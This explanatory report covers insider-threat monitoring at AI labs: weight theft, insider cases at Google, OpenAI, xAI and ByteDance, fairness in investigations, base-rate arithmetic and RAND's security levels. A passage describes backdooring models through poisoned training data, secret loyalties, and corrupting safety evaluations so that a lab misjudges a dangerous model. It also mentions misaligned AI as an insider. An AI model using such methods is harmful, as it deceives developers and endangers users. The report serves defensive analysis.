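# Insider threat monitoring at AI labs and its effects on fairness and reporting

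## What AI labs guard, who their insiders are, and what makes a procedure fair

Insider threat monitoring means collecting and analysing records of what an organisation's staff do, to detect theft, leaks or sabotage by people who have permission to be there. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), monitor staff because a rival or a foreign government would pay a great deal for what those staff can access. The same labs rely on staff to speak up when a colleague behaves oddly, or when management wants to release a model that has failed its safety tests. The main difficulty is that people who feel watched may speak up less.

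### What a lab has to lose

Labs guard a model's weights most closely. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company, mostly because a thief would pay only to run the model, not to train it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) at the time.

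The theft of model weights also can't be reversed. A lab that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) why the lab loses these controls after a theft. The thief runs the model on other machines, where the lab can't monitor it, and can remove its trained-in refusals with a little further training. The thief can also pass on more copies, and the lab could never confirm that all of them had been deleted. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with harm done inside the company, where the developer still controls the model.

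RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was "irreversibly leaked", citing models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible because RAND was counting leaks that everyone could see. A competent spy would leave little to document, so the absence of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened.

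Weights are bulky, running to terabytes, but a lab's training methods and the architecture of its models (the layout of the network before training) are small enough for an engineer to memorize. RAND points out that many more people also need to know them. A lab's plans are valuable too. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

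A saboteur changes the model without taking it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes model sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which trains something into it. Subversion may add a backdoor, harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular phrase or setting triggers it. It may also add a secret loyalty, which makes the model work for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. Ordinary performance tests detect lost capability fairly easily, but they can miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

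The main way to tamper with a model is to poison its training data. An outsider can plant text on the public internet and hope that a lab collects it. The data for the later stages of training comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes an insider, who can also study the lab's filters and write examples to get past them. A small amount of poisoned data may be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters. Delaney and colleagues add that an insider could corrupt safety research or evaluations so that the lab draws the wrong conclusion about a dangerous model. A lab can go back to an earlier saved version, but only if it finds the damage.

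### Who the insiders are

*Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, including contractors and former staff. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses a narrower definition, a person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Everyone who works at a lab is an insider under CISA's definition, but nearly all of them are harmless, and the lab may have no insiders in the narrower sense. Monitoring has to start from the broader group to find anyone in the narrower one. Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages, whether by intent, under pressure or through carelessness.

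The recruited spy works for an outside party, typically a foreign state. Some spies take the job in order to spy, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists deceptive remote hiring among the threats to labs, with North Korean operatives as its example. But Martin and Mercer, drawing on case histories, report that most known insiders turned after they joined. A background check at hiring can't catch someone who is still honest at the time, which is probably the best single argument for monitoring people who already work at a lab.

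Another type of insider is the employee who leaves with files, usually with the next job in mind. CISA describes people who took proprietary data in the false hope of advancing their careers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered models, mentions former Tesla engineers accused of taking driving software to a Chinese company. This type overlaps with the spy, because a government may back the new employer.

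Aggrieved saboteurs want revenge, often for a missed promotion or a dismissal. Seniority does not reliably predict how much damage they can do. The TrojAI report cites an intern who allegedly disrupted model training by altering code, while Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Executives may also have influence over the people who review the logs.

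Careless employees mean no harm. CISA divides them into those who are negligent and those who have an accident. Negligent employees know a rule and ignore it, for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. An accident might be sending a confidential document to a mistyped address.

A leaker gives a journalist something the company wanted to keep private, for reasons that range from vanity to public spirit. A whistleblower is a member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone, inside or outside it, who can act on the information. An engineer who tells the board that a colleague faked a safety test is a whistleblower, though no secret has left the company. If the engineer tells a newspaper, the disclosure may be both whistleblowing and a leak. Peer reporting, which means telling the organisation about a colleague's suspicious or wrongful conduct,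 overlaps with whistleblowing and is the kind of disclosure that a security department wants.

CISA lists "unauthorized disclosure of information" alongside espionage and sabotage, with no exception for disclosures of wrongdoing. But some of these disclosures do a lot of good. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) describes an insider whose safety reports to US regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. AIWI supports such people and picks its cases accordingly, but a recall of that size is hard to dismiss.

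The insiders discussed here are people, though AI agents now count as possible insiders too. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the idea to models whose goals differ from what humans intended.

These people are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose that late on a Sunday a researcher opens forty test reports on another team's model, copies them into one folder and sends the folder to a private email account. The lab's software records an odd hour, files outside the researcher's own work, a bulk copy and a transfer out. The same record could come from a thief who plans to sell the reports, a leaker who plans to give them to a reporter, or someone who has seen the model fail its safety tests, has heard that the release will go ahead anyway, and wants proof before the files disappear. The three differ in purpose, which the log doesn't record. An expert comment in Security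 Magazine covers part of this problem: when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account.

Security teams call an alert that points to an innocent person a false positive. The would-be whistleblower in the example doesn't fit the term neatly, because the files did leave the lab and the lab may well have a rule against that. A better detector would not settle the matter, so someone has to ask the researcher why the files left and be willing to believe the answer.

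### Watching people and limiting everyone

A lab can also protect itself without judging individuals, by using structural controls. These are limits that apply to everyone whatever their conduct, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights, or a cap on how much data can leave the network. RAND recommends both insider threat programmes and structural controls, including fewer people with access, fewer copies of the weights and, in time, physical limits on bandwidth.

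Nevo illustrates the first of those limits with a calculation. If 50 employees have full access to the weights, and each has a 98 per cent chance of not stealing them, the chance that nobody steals them is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 per cent. That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. With ten employees, the chance that nobody steals them rises to about 82 per cent. Nevo chose the 98 per cent figure as an illustration rather than measuring it, and the calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. Still, for any figure below 100 per cent, giving fewer people access lowers the risk, and it doesn't require reading employees' messages.

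The cap on outgoing data works because models are large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the cap is one gigabyte a day, copying the model out takes more than five years. Under two-person approval, a thief needs an accomplice, or at least a colleague who approves requests without checking them.

These controls do little to protect ideas. A bandwidth cap can't stop someone from taking a training method that fits on one page, and researchers do worse work when they can't read each other's. Former employees and others told AsiaOne that for years, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own job. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly restricted repositories. When a lab chooses to leave information open to its staff, monitoring who reads it is one of the few protections left, but monitoring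 can't stop people from memorizing what they read.

Labs combine technical limits with monitoring. OpenAI, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, lists access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, along with insider-risk programmes. These measures affect employees very differently. A cap on outgoing data applies equally to a director and an intern without treating anyone as a suspect, while monitoring produces a record about a person that someone else eventually has to judge.

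### Three ways a decision can be unfair

Workplace psychologists have standard terms for how people react to such judgements. *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) sets them out in a review of 493 independent samples. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an organisation makes a decision, based on whether the process is consistent, accurate, unbiased and open to input from the people it affects. Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of the outcome. Interactional justice is the perceived fairness of how people are treated during the process, and the review splits it into interpersonal justice (respect) and informational justice (honest, adequate explanation).

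Suppose a lab installs software that scores every researcher's file activity. When a score crosses a threshold, the security team suspends that researcher's access while it investigates. An engineer who has done nothing wrong loses access for ten days.

Distributive justice concerns the outcome for the engineer, who loses ten days, misses a deadline and perhaps gets a bad reputation, while executives whose laptops are outside the scheme risk nothing. Procedural justice concerns how the suspension came about, including whether the same threshold applied to everyone, whether the record was accurate, and whether the engineer could explain the downloads before the security team cut off access. Researchers call this chance to give one's view before a decision "voice". Interactional justice concerns whether the security officer was civil and whether the lab had told staff truthfully what the software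 records and why.

The length of a suspension doesn't always determine how much someone resents it. The engineer might accept the ten days after a proper hearing and an apology. A colleague who got access back within the hour might stay angry for a year because the suspension notice was the first they had heard of the monitoring software.

All three are perceptions, which is a limitation. Staff might rate a sloppy system as fair if the lab explained it warmly. High ratings are evidence of how people feel and perhaps of how they will behave, but they don't establish that the system accuses the right people.

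### Why labs need both acceptance and candour

Staff notice things that software doesn't, such as a colleague who suddenly has money or a door that never locks. CISA's advice has reflected this since its 2020 guide to insider threats, which *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Mitigation Guide for Critical Infrastructure* describes as resting on a supportive climate of accountability and mutual respect that encourages reporting. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reported that the agency revised the guide in September 2026, adding guidance on AI, remote work and hostile departures.

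Employees may volunteer information that a security team needs, even when they and management disagree about how seriously the company takes security. Five people familiar with the matter told AsiaOne that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. The company's spokesperson replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively".

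Close monitoring can discourage those employees from reporting problems. Someone who reports that a sensitive folder is open to the whole company has usually opened the folder, and the log will show it. If they expect the security team to treat that entry as evidence against them, keeping quiet is safer. This is called a chilling effect, in which people give up legitimate speech or reporting for fear of being watched or punished. A lab still needs monitoring, because a careful spy gives colleagues very little to notice. It also needs its staff to accept the logs and still report what they know, even when it embarrasses the people who read the logs.

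## Incident records: what insiders at AI companies have done

In four cases from the past few years, AI companies caught, or say they caught, one of their own people stealing, eavesdropping or sabotaging. The evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, faces a criminal charge over a recorder hidden in a conference room but has not stood trial. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made its accusations against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in a civil suit. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of disrupting model training in 2024, and most of the public detail comes from ByteDance itself.

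| Case | Asset | Access held | Earlier signs | What first exposed it | Delay | What logs and cameras added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted of trade-secret theft, appealing) | Designs of AI chips and data-centre software | Authorised, through his job | Undeclared roles at two Chinese companies; a long stay in China | An alert on new uploads made from China | Over 18 months to the first alert, 19 to the main theft | More than 1,000 earlier uploads; a colleague scanning his badge |
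| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged, presumed innocent) | Talk in an executive conference room | No right to use the room; ordinary staff access elsewhere | Questions to an internal AI tool; presence near the room | OpenAI personnel found a recorder | About two days | Footage from ten days in September; a record of the questions |
| Li, xAI (civil allegations) | Confidential files about xAI's Grok model | Authorised, through engineering work | A job offer from OpenAI; a large sale of xAI stock | xAI's review of its security logs | A few weeks | A record of the copying |
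| Intern, ByteDance (company's allegation) | Training of a research model | Authorised, as an intern | A reported grievance over computing resources | Not explained in ByteDance's statement | Not explained | Not explained |

### Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to write software for the data centres where the company trains and runs large AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he took more than 1,000 files on the design of Google's AI chips, the machines built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The files were very valuable to a startup, even though they were not model weights. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

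Google was monitoring its staff the whole time. The indictment describes software that logged data transfers out of the network, and a database of badge scans and logins that automated tools and analysts checked. For example, the security team got an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another.

Ding uploaded files to a personal cloud account on and off from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer. He spent nearly five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company there, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company. The indictment says the way he copied the files helped him avoid immediate detection.

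Google first noticed Ding transferring files in December 2023, when he was in China again and sent more to a second personal account. An investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted every copy, but did not mention the thousand files he had taken earlier. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing in November. According to the indictment, Google only then cut off his network access, locked his laptop and searched his past activity, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

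So Google had records of the main theft from the first upload, but for 19 months it had no reason to review them. It is not clear that collecting more data would have helped.

The three-week gap between the interview and the search probably harmed Google. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the affidavit. Asking Ding for his side of the story was fair, because people do save copies of their work for innocent reasons. But Google could have checked his answer against its own logs that same day. Such a check on someone who has already set off an alert places very little burden on an honest employee and may well clear them.

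At least one colleague knew something odd was going on. Google's camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance on three days in December when Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this. Bloomberg Government identifies the helper as one of Ding's former interns. Nothing in the indictment suggests that the helper knew about the files, and a former intern may find it hard to refuse or report a senior engineer's request for a favour. Still, the request was a warning sign that the helper could have reported in early December. Google discovered the badge scans on 29 December, when it reviewed the footage because it already suspected Ding. The indictment's account of how Google caught him doesn't mention the alert for badges and logins in different places, so it's unclear whether that alert fired.

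The main dispute at trial was how well Google had guarded the documents, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Prosecutors, who had an interest in making Google's security sound thorough, said in the indictment that Google restricted the files to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers answered that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. The jury convicted him on all counts in three hours. If the defence's figure is even roughly right, Google had far more people to watch than it needed to. Narrower access might not have stopped Ding, though, because his job covered the material.

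In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven of Ding's convictions for economic espionage and upheld the seven for theft of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge wrote that the evidence suggested, at most, that Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Wire China adds that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

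On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. Each count carried up to ten years in prison. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US has sanctioned his business network.

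On the surviving evidence, Ding was an employee who took files for his next venture, not a recruited spy. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It is worrying that such a theft went unnoticed for a year and a half. A disciplined thief would presumably have done better, although Google may guard its weights much more closely than it guarded these documents.

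### The recorder at OpenAI

The case against Alfozan concerns spoken conversations, which limits on outgoing data cannot protect. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI personnel found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Leaders used the room to discuss unreleased research and product plans and to brief government officials.

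Alfozan had no authority to use the room, which only executives and their assistants could book, according to the FBI agent's affidavit reported in Gioino (2026), *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*. The booking rule evidently did not keep out whoever planted the recorder. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the building placed Alfozan near it on ten days in September, including for about four hours on the day of the alleged installation. By 5 October the room had a camera, and prosecutors say its footage shows Alfozan looking behind the television. FBI agents arrested him four days later.

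Investigators also found earlier signs in the records of an AI tool OpenAI provides to staff. According to the affidavit, about six weeks before the discovery, Alfozan asked the tool which rooms held six or more people and where important meetings took place. AsiaOne, citing a court filing, reports that he also used it to look up documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he had regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the queries had triggered any warning before the recorder was found, but had received no reply by publication.

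I would be hard to build a useful alarm out of those signs.

Most employees ask where meetings happen at some point, and a Saudi engineer might well be curious about the company's dealings with Saudi Arabia. The queries look suspicious now because someone later found a recorder. A system that flagged them in August would also have flagged many harmless people, and if it gave weight to nationality, it would have flagged some groups more than others. Ding's long stay in China raises the same problem, since many engineers have family there.

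Much of the case remains unproven. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with a single violation of the federal Wiretap Act, for which the maximum sentence is five years. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files, so it isn't known whether the device captured a conversation. On 19 October a judge ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November the judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The defence said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026),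 which cites CNBC's coverage.

We can infer little about the two companies' monitoring from the difference between the two-day delay and Google's 19 months, because anyone who looked behind the television could have found the recorder. The "OpenAI personnel" who found it could have been a security team on a routine sweep or an assistant plugging in a cable. In either case, the footage helped investigators decide whom to suspect only after someone had found the recorder.

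### Li at xAI and the intern at ByteDance

xAI sued Li in a federal court in California in August 2025. Its complaint alleges that Li, who had worked on the company's Grok model, copied confidential files that July after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI says that it found the copying in its security logs within weeks, after Li had resigned, and that Li admitted to it at a meeting in August. A complaint gives only one side's account.

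If xAI's account is right, logs were more useful here than in the other two cases because they first revealed the copying. The timing also suggests a fairly mild form of monitoring, in which a lab reviews the recent file transfers of every departing employee, whatever their rank or destination, and tells staff in advance that it does so. Taking a new job and selling stock are normal, and treating them as grounds for suspicion would insult nearly everyone who leaves. A review of all departing employees would also have had a good chance of catching Ding, whose uploads were already in Google's records when he resigned.

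ByteDance's case is the only one of the four about sabotage. In October 2024, the company said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said its commercial products were unaffected and that online rumours of tens of millions of dollars in damage were exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Press reports said the intern had a grievance over how computing resources were allocated.

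ByteDance's statement left out how the company found the interference and how long it lasted, the details another lab would most want. Sabotage can be hard to recognise because training runs often fail for innocent reasons. A log might show who changed a piece of code but not whether the change was an attack or a mistake. Requiring a second person to approve changes to training code would make sabotage harder, whoever attempts it, and would also catch honest errors.

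### What OpenAI's staff had already reported

Logs record what people do with their access, but employees can point out that the access is too wide before anyone abuses it. Some OpenAI staff did this for years in their warnings about security. According to AsiaOne, access was wide because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, where some employees feared a motivated intruder could find it.

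The size and disorder of the shared repository may once have put off some attackers. AI agents can now search that much material quickly, which makes the staff's warning more serious than when they first gave it. Alfozan allegedly took advantage of a related weakness by using an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel.

OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says that the shared repository does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights, and that it has restricted access to sensitive work. The company also appears to have started acting on the problem. Two people told AsiaOne that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said that he moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, which was before anyone found the recorder.

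Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources, some of them former employees who may be unhappy with the company, and nobody has publicly linked a theft to the shared repository. Still, five people described the same weakness, and OpenAI's own restrictions suggest that it came to share at least some of their concern. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, offered one explanation for the delay, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If that's right, the company knew about the weakness but wasn't willing enough to slow down to fix it. More monitoring of staff would not have changed that, and could have made them less likely to raise the next warning.

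### Weights, and the cases that never become public

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Ding took design documents, and the charge against Alfozan concerns conversations. Neither criminal case changes the finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But that finding is now a year old, and a company that lost its weights in 2026 could have told only the authorities.

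Court records leave out insiders who were never caught, and these may differ from the ones who were, since careless thieves are easier to catch and prosecute. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the insiders they catch, because a trial publicises the company's weaknesses and defence lawyers can list them, as Ding's lawyers did.

Most failed attempts are also missing from court records. Someone who tries to copy a model and runs into a cap on outgoing data may give up, leaving nothing worth prosecuting. Case records therefore contain little evidence that structural controls work, while logs and camera footage appear often because prosecutors need them as evidence. Anyone who judged security measures by court cases alone would overrate monitoring.

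The records also don't show how many innocent people each company investigated. An indictment could look the same whether the lab questioned two employees or two hundred to find one thief. The only interview in the records of Ding's case is with Ding, who was guilty. Google presumably interviewed other employees that December who had good explanations, and how it treated them would affect whether they and their colleagues came forward later. Alfozan could yet be added to the number of innocent people investigated. If a jury acquits him, he will have spent more than six weeks in jail on a charge that the government could not prove.

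## Company documents and security standards: how monitoring works

Court records begin with a suspect, but by then a monitoring programme has already sorted through the activity of thousands of people, nearly all of whom did nothing wrong. Labs publish little about how they do this. RAND's recommended measures and what prosecutors disclosed about Google in Ding's case suggest seven steps: vetting, logging, a baseline of normal behaviour, an alert, triage by an analyst, an investigation and a decision about the person.

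### From the background check to the decision

Vetting starts before the first day of work. The lab, or a screening firm it hires, checks the applicant's identity and criminal record and contacts former employers. For sensitive posts it may also ask about debts and foreign contacts. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in a 2026 securities filing that the company has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Anthropic also warns in the filing that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join. RAND therefore recommends repeated vetting, with background checks for every employee and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems.

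An applicant rejected over a relative abroad or an old debt may never learn the reason, and so can't correct a mistake. Nationality is especially awkward because labs have a legal reason to ask about it. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the same filing, people of certain nationalities may need official authorisation to see Anthropic's technology or source code, even inside the United States. But needing authorisation isn't evidence of dishonesty, and it would be unfair to let nationality raise someone's risk score later.

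Once someone has joined, the lab records what they do on its systems. RAND's most basic requirement is a log of which account opened the weights and when. Its next level adds a record of every sensitive interaction, including changes to code that can reach the weights. It also requires monitoring software on each device before the device joins the internal network. Companies keep other records as well. Google keeps badge scans, and OpenAI keeps the questions its staff ask its internal AI tool.

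Nobody reads most of this material, but a few administrators can search it. It may include private matters, such as a message to a doctor or a lawyer. A company that collects records to guard against theft can later use them for other purposes. OpenAI reportedly does this by running a version of ChatGPT over them to trace leaks. RAND recommends keeping the logs in a system where nobody can edit existing entries. This protects honest staff as well as the company, because an administrator with a grudge can't alter a colleague's records.

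Software then works out what is normal for each person or team. A simple version calculates the average number of files a researcher opens in a day and the standard deviation, which measures how much that number usually varies. If the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 10, a day with 60 files is four standard deviations above average. Such a day may happen every few months, because people join projects, prepare for reviews and clear backlogs. If office work followed a bell curve, which it doesn't, it would happen about once in 30,000 days.

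Baselines work worst for new employees, who have no history, and for people with irregular jobs or lives, such as safety evaluators whose job is to read other teams' files and parents who log in at midnight. A patient thief may be flagged less often. Ding's uploads went on long enough for a system that learns from recent behaviour to start treating them as normal.

The system raises an alert when a score passes a threshold or when someone breaks a fixed rule, such as Google's rule about a badge and a login being used in different places. RAND also describes decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open. Opening the copy triggers an alert. Many of the experts RAND consulted doubt that decoys work. Decoys should at least produce few false positives, although they would flag a conscientious engineer who looks for security gaps in order to report them.

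A security analyst then looks at the alert, usually alongside the person's name, job and recent activity. For the researcher who copied forty test reports on a Sunday, the analyst might check for a deadline or an approved request that explains the transfer. Asking the researcher's manager is often quicker, but the manager may remember the question at the next promotion round, whatever the answer was. An analyst who has closed thirty harmless alerts in a row may also close the next one without much thought and miss a real threat.

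If no innocent explanation turns up, investigators take over, usually joined by lawyers and human resources staff. They search older logs, copy the contents of the researcher's laptop and read messages, including those from colleagues who happened to write to the researcher. They may find no theft but learn that the researcher is looking for another job or has contacted a regulator. The researcher often doesn't know about the search until the interview, when the investigators may already have made up their minds.

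Finally, an executive, usually with legal advice, decides whether to clear the person, restrict their access, dismiss them or call the police. RAND's second level includes telling law enforcement about severe breaches "or suspicion thereof", so the police may hear of an allegation before anyone has confirmed it. For an engineer on a work visa, dismissal can also mean leaving the country. Even an employee whom the company clears may lose out on access or promotions if the people who grant them can still see the file.

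### Why most alerts point to innocent people

Thieves are so rare that even a good detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, two of whom are thieves, and its system catches 90 per cent of thieves and flags 1 per cent of innocent staff each year. On average, it would flag 1.8 thieves (2 × 0.9) and about 50 innocent people (4,998 × 0.01). Only about 3.5 per cent of those flagged would be guilty (1.8 ÷ 51.8).

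| Detector | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of thieves, flags 1% of innocent staff | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Catches every thief, flags 1% of innocent staff | 2 | 50 | 3.8% |
| Catches 90% of thieves, flags 0.1% of innocent staff | 1.8 | 5 | 26% |

Catching every thief barely improves the result, because the system still flags 25 innocent people for each thief. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent helps far more, though the system still flags almost three. In a year with no thieves, every alert is false however good the detector is.

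A false-positive rate of 1 per cent a year is also harder to reach than it sounds. Software that scores 5,000 people on each of 250 working days produces 1.25 million scores a year. To raise only 50 false alerts in that time, it can flag an innocent person just once in every 25,000 scores. If it does so once in every 1,000, the security team gets 1,250 false alerts a year, or five every working day.

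Monitoring can still be worthwhile at these rates. A small team could quietly look into all 52 alerts a year, or one a week. It hardly matters that 96 per cent of alerts are false if each one only leads someone to check a calendar, but if the lab suspends an account after every alert, it suspends about 28 innocent people for every thief it stops.

Triage helps because it is a second test. Suppose analysts clear 90 per cent of the innocent people they look at and wrongly clear 10 per cent of the thieves. About five innocent people and 1.6 thieves go on to an investigation, so roughly one suspect in four is guilty. That is nearly as good as the detector with the 0.1 per cent rate. But the analysts need information the software didn't have, such as the researcher's own explanation. Analysts who only reread the same log will tend to repeat the software's mistakes.

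The average also doesn't show how false alarms are distributed among employees. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees travel often to see family abroad, and the system wrongly flags 3 per cent of them each year but only 0.5 per cent of everyone else. The total is still 50, so the lab's overall error rate is unchanged, but the travellers get 30 of the alerts. Over ten years, if each year's alerts are independent, about a quarter of the travellers would face at least one false alarm, compared with about a twentieth of their colleagues.

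### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights sets out five security levels, which some labs and journalists now use as a common scale. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, only two of them specialists in insider threats. It defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table separates structural controls from measures aimed at individuals.

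| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of structural controls | Examples of vetting and surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff | Log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops | Record of all sensitive interactions; fake phishing emails to test staff |
| 3 | Crime groups and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard; two people approve changes to sensitive code | Background checks; six-monthly screening; automated search for anomalies |
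| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on outgoing data; a day's wait before code changes take effect | A reliability programme like the US one for nuclear weapons staff; integrity tests |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network or inside specialised hardware | Supervised access for everyone |

RAND's security levels cover insider threats only from level 3 up. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that level 2 should withstand, but warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5, the highest.

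The third level relies on colleagues as well as software. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy. But the figure comes only from cases that ended in conviction, and people reinterpret what they saw once they know how a case ended. It doesn't show how many innocent employees also worried their colleagues.

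RAND recommends telling staff at level 3 that the lab monitors their interactions with the weights, mainly to deter thieves. At level 4 it adds monitoring systems that most employees can't see. A lab can do both if it explains what kinds of activity it records and why, and keeps only the detection rules secret. If staff discover a category of surveillance that the lab never mentioned, the lab has failed at informational justice, even if every alert was accurate.

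Some of the level 4 measures rest on thin evidence. RAND suggests occasional integrity tests, conceding that it is unclear how well they predict misconduct but arguing that some forms deter it. A more promising idea at the same level is to tell staff how to report suspicious access to an outside body such as the FBI when a senior official is involved. Internal reporting probably won't stop an executive who can override the security team if the reports go to that same executive.

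### How limits on everyone work

RAND's structural controls start by limiting how many people can access the weights. At level 3, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. If each person has a 98 per cent chance of being honest, as in Nevo's illustration, the chance that all hundred are honest is only 13 per cent, which is why RAND doesn't let those hundred read the weights freely.

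In one RAND example, researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take 285 years. A compressed or partial copy can still work well, so RAND advises labs to plan as though the weights were at least ten times smaller. A tenfold reduction would cut the time to 28 years.

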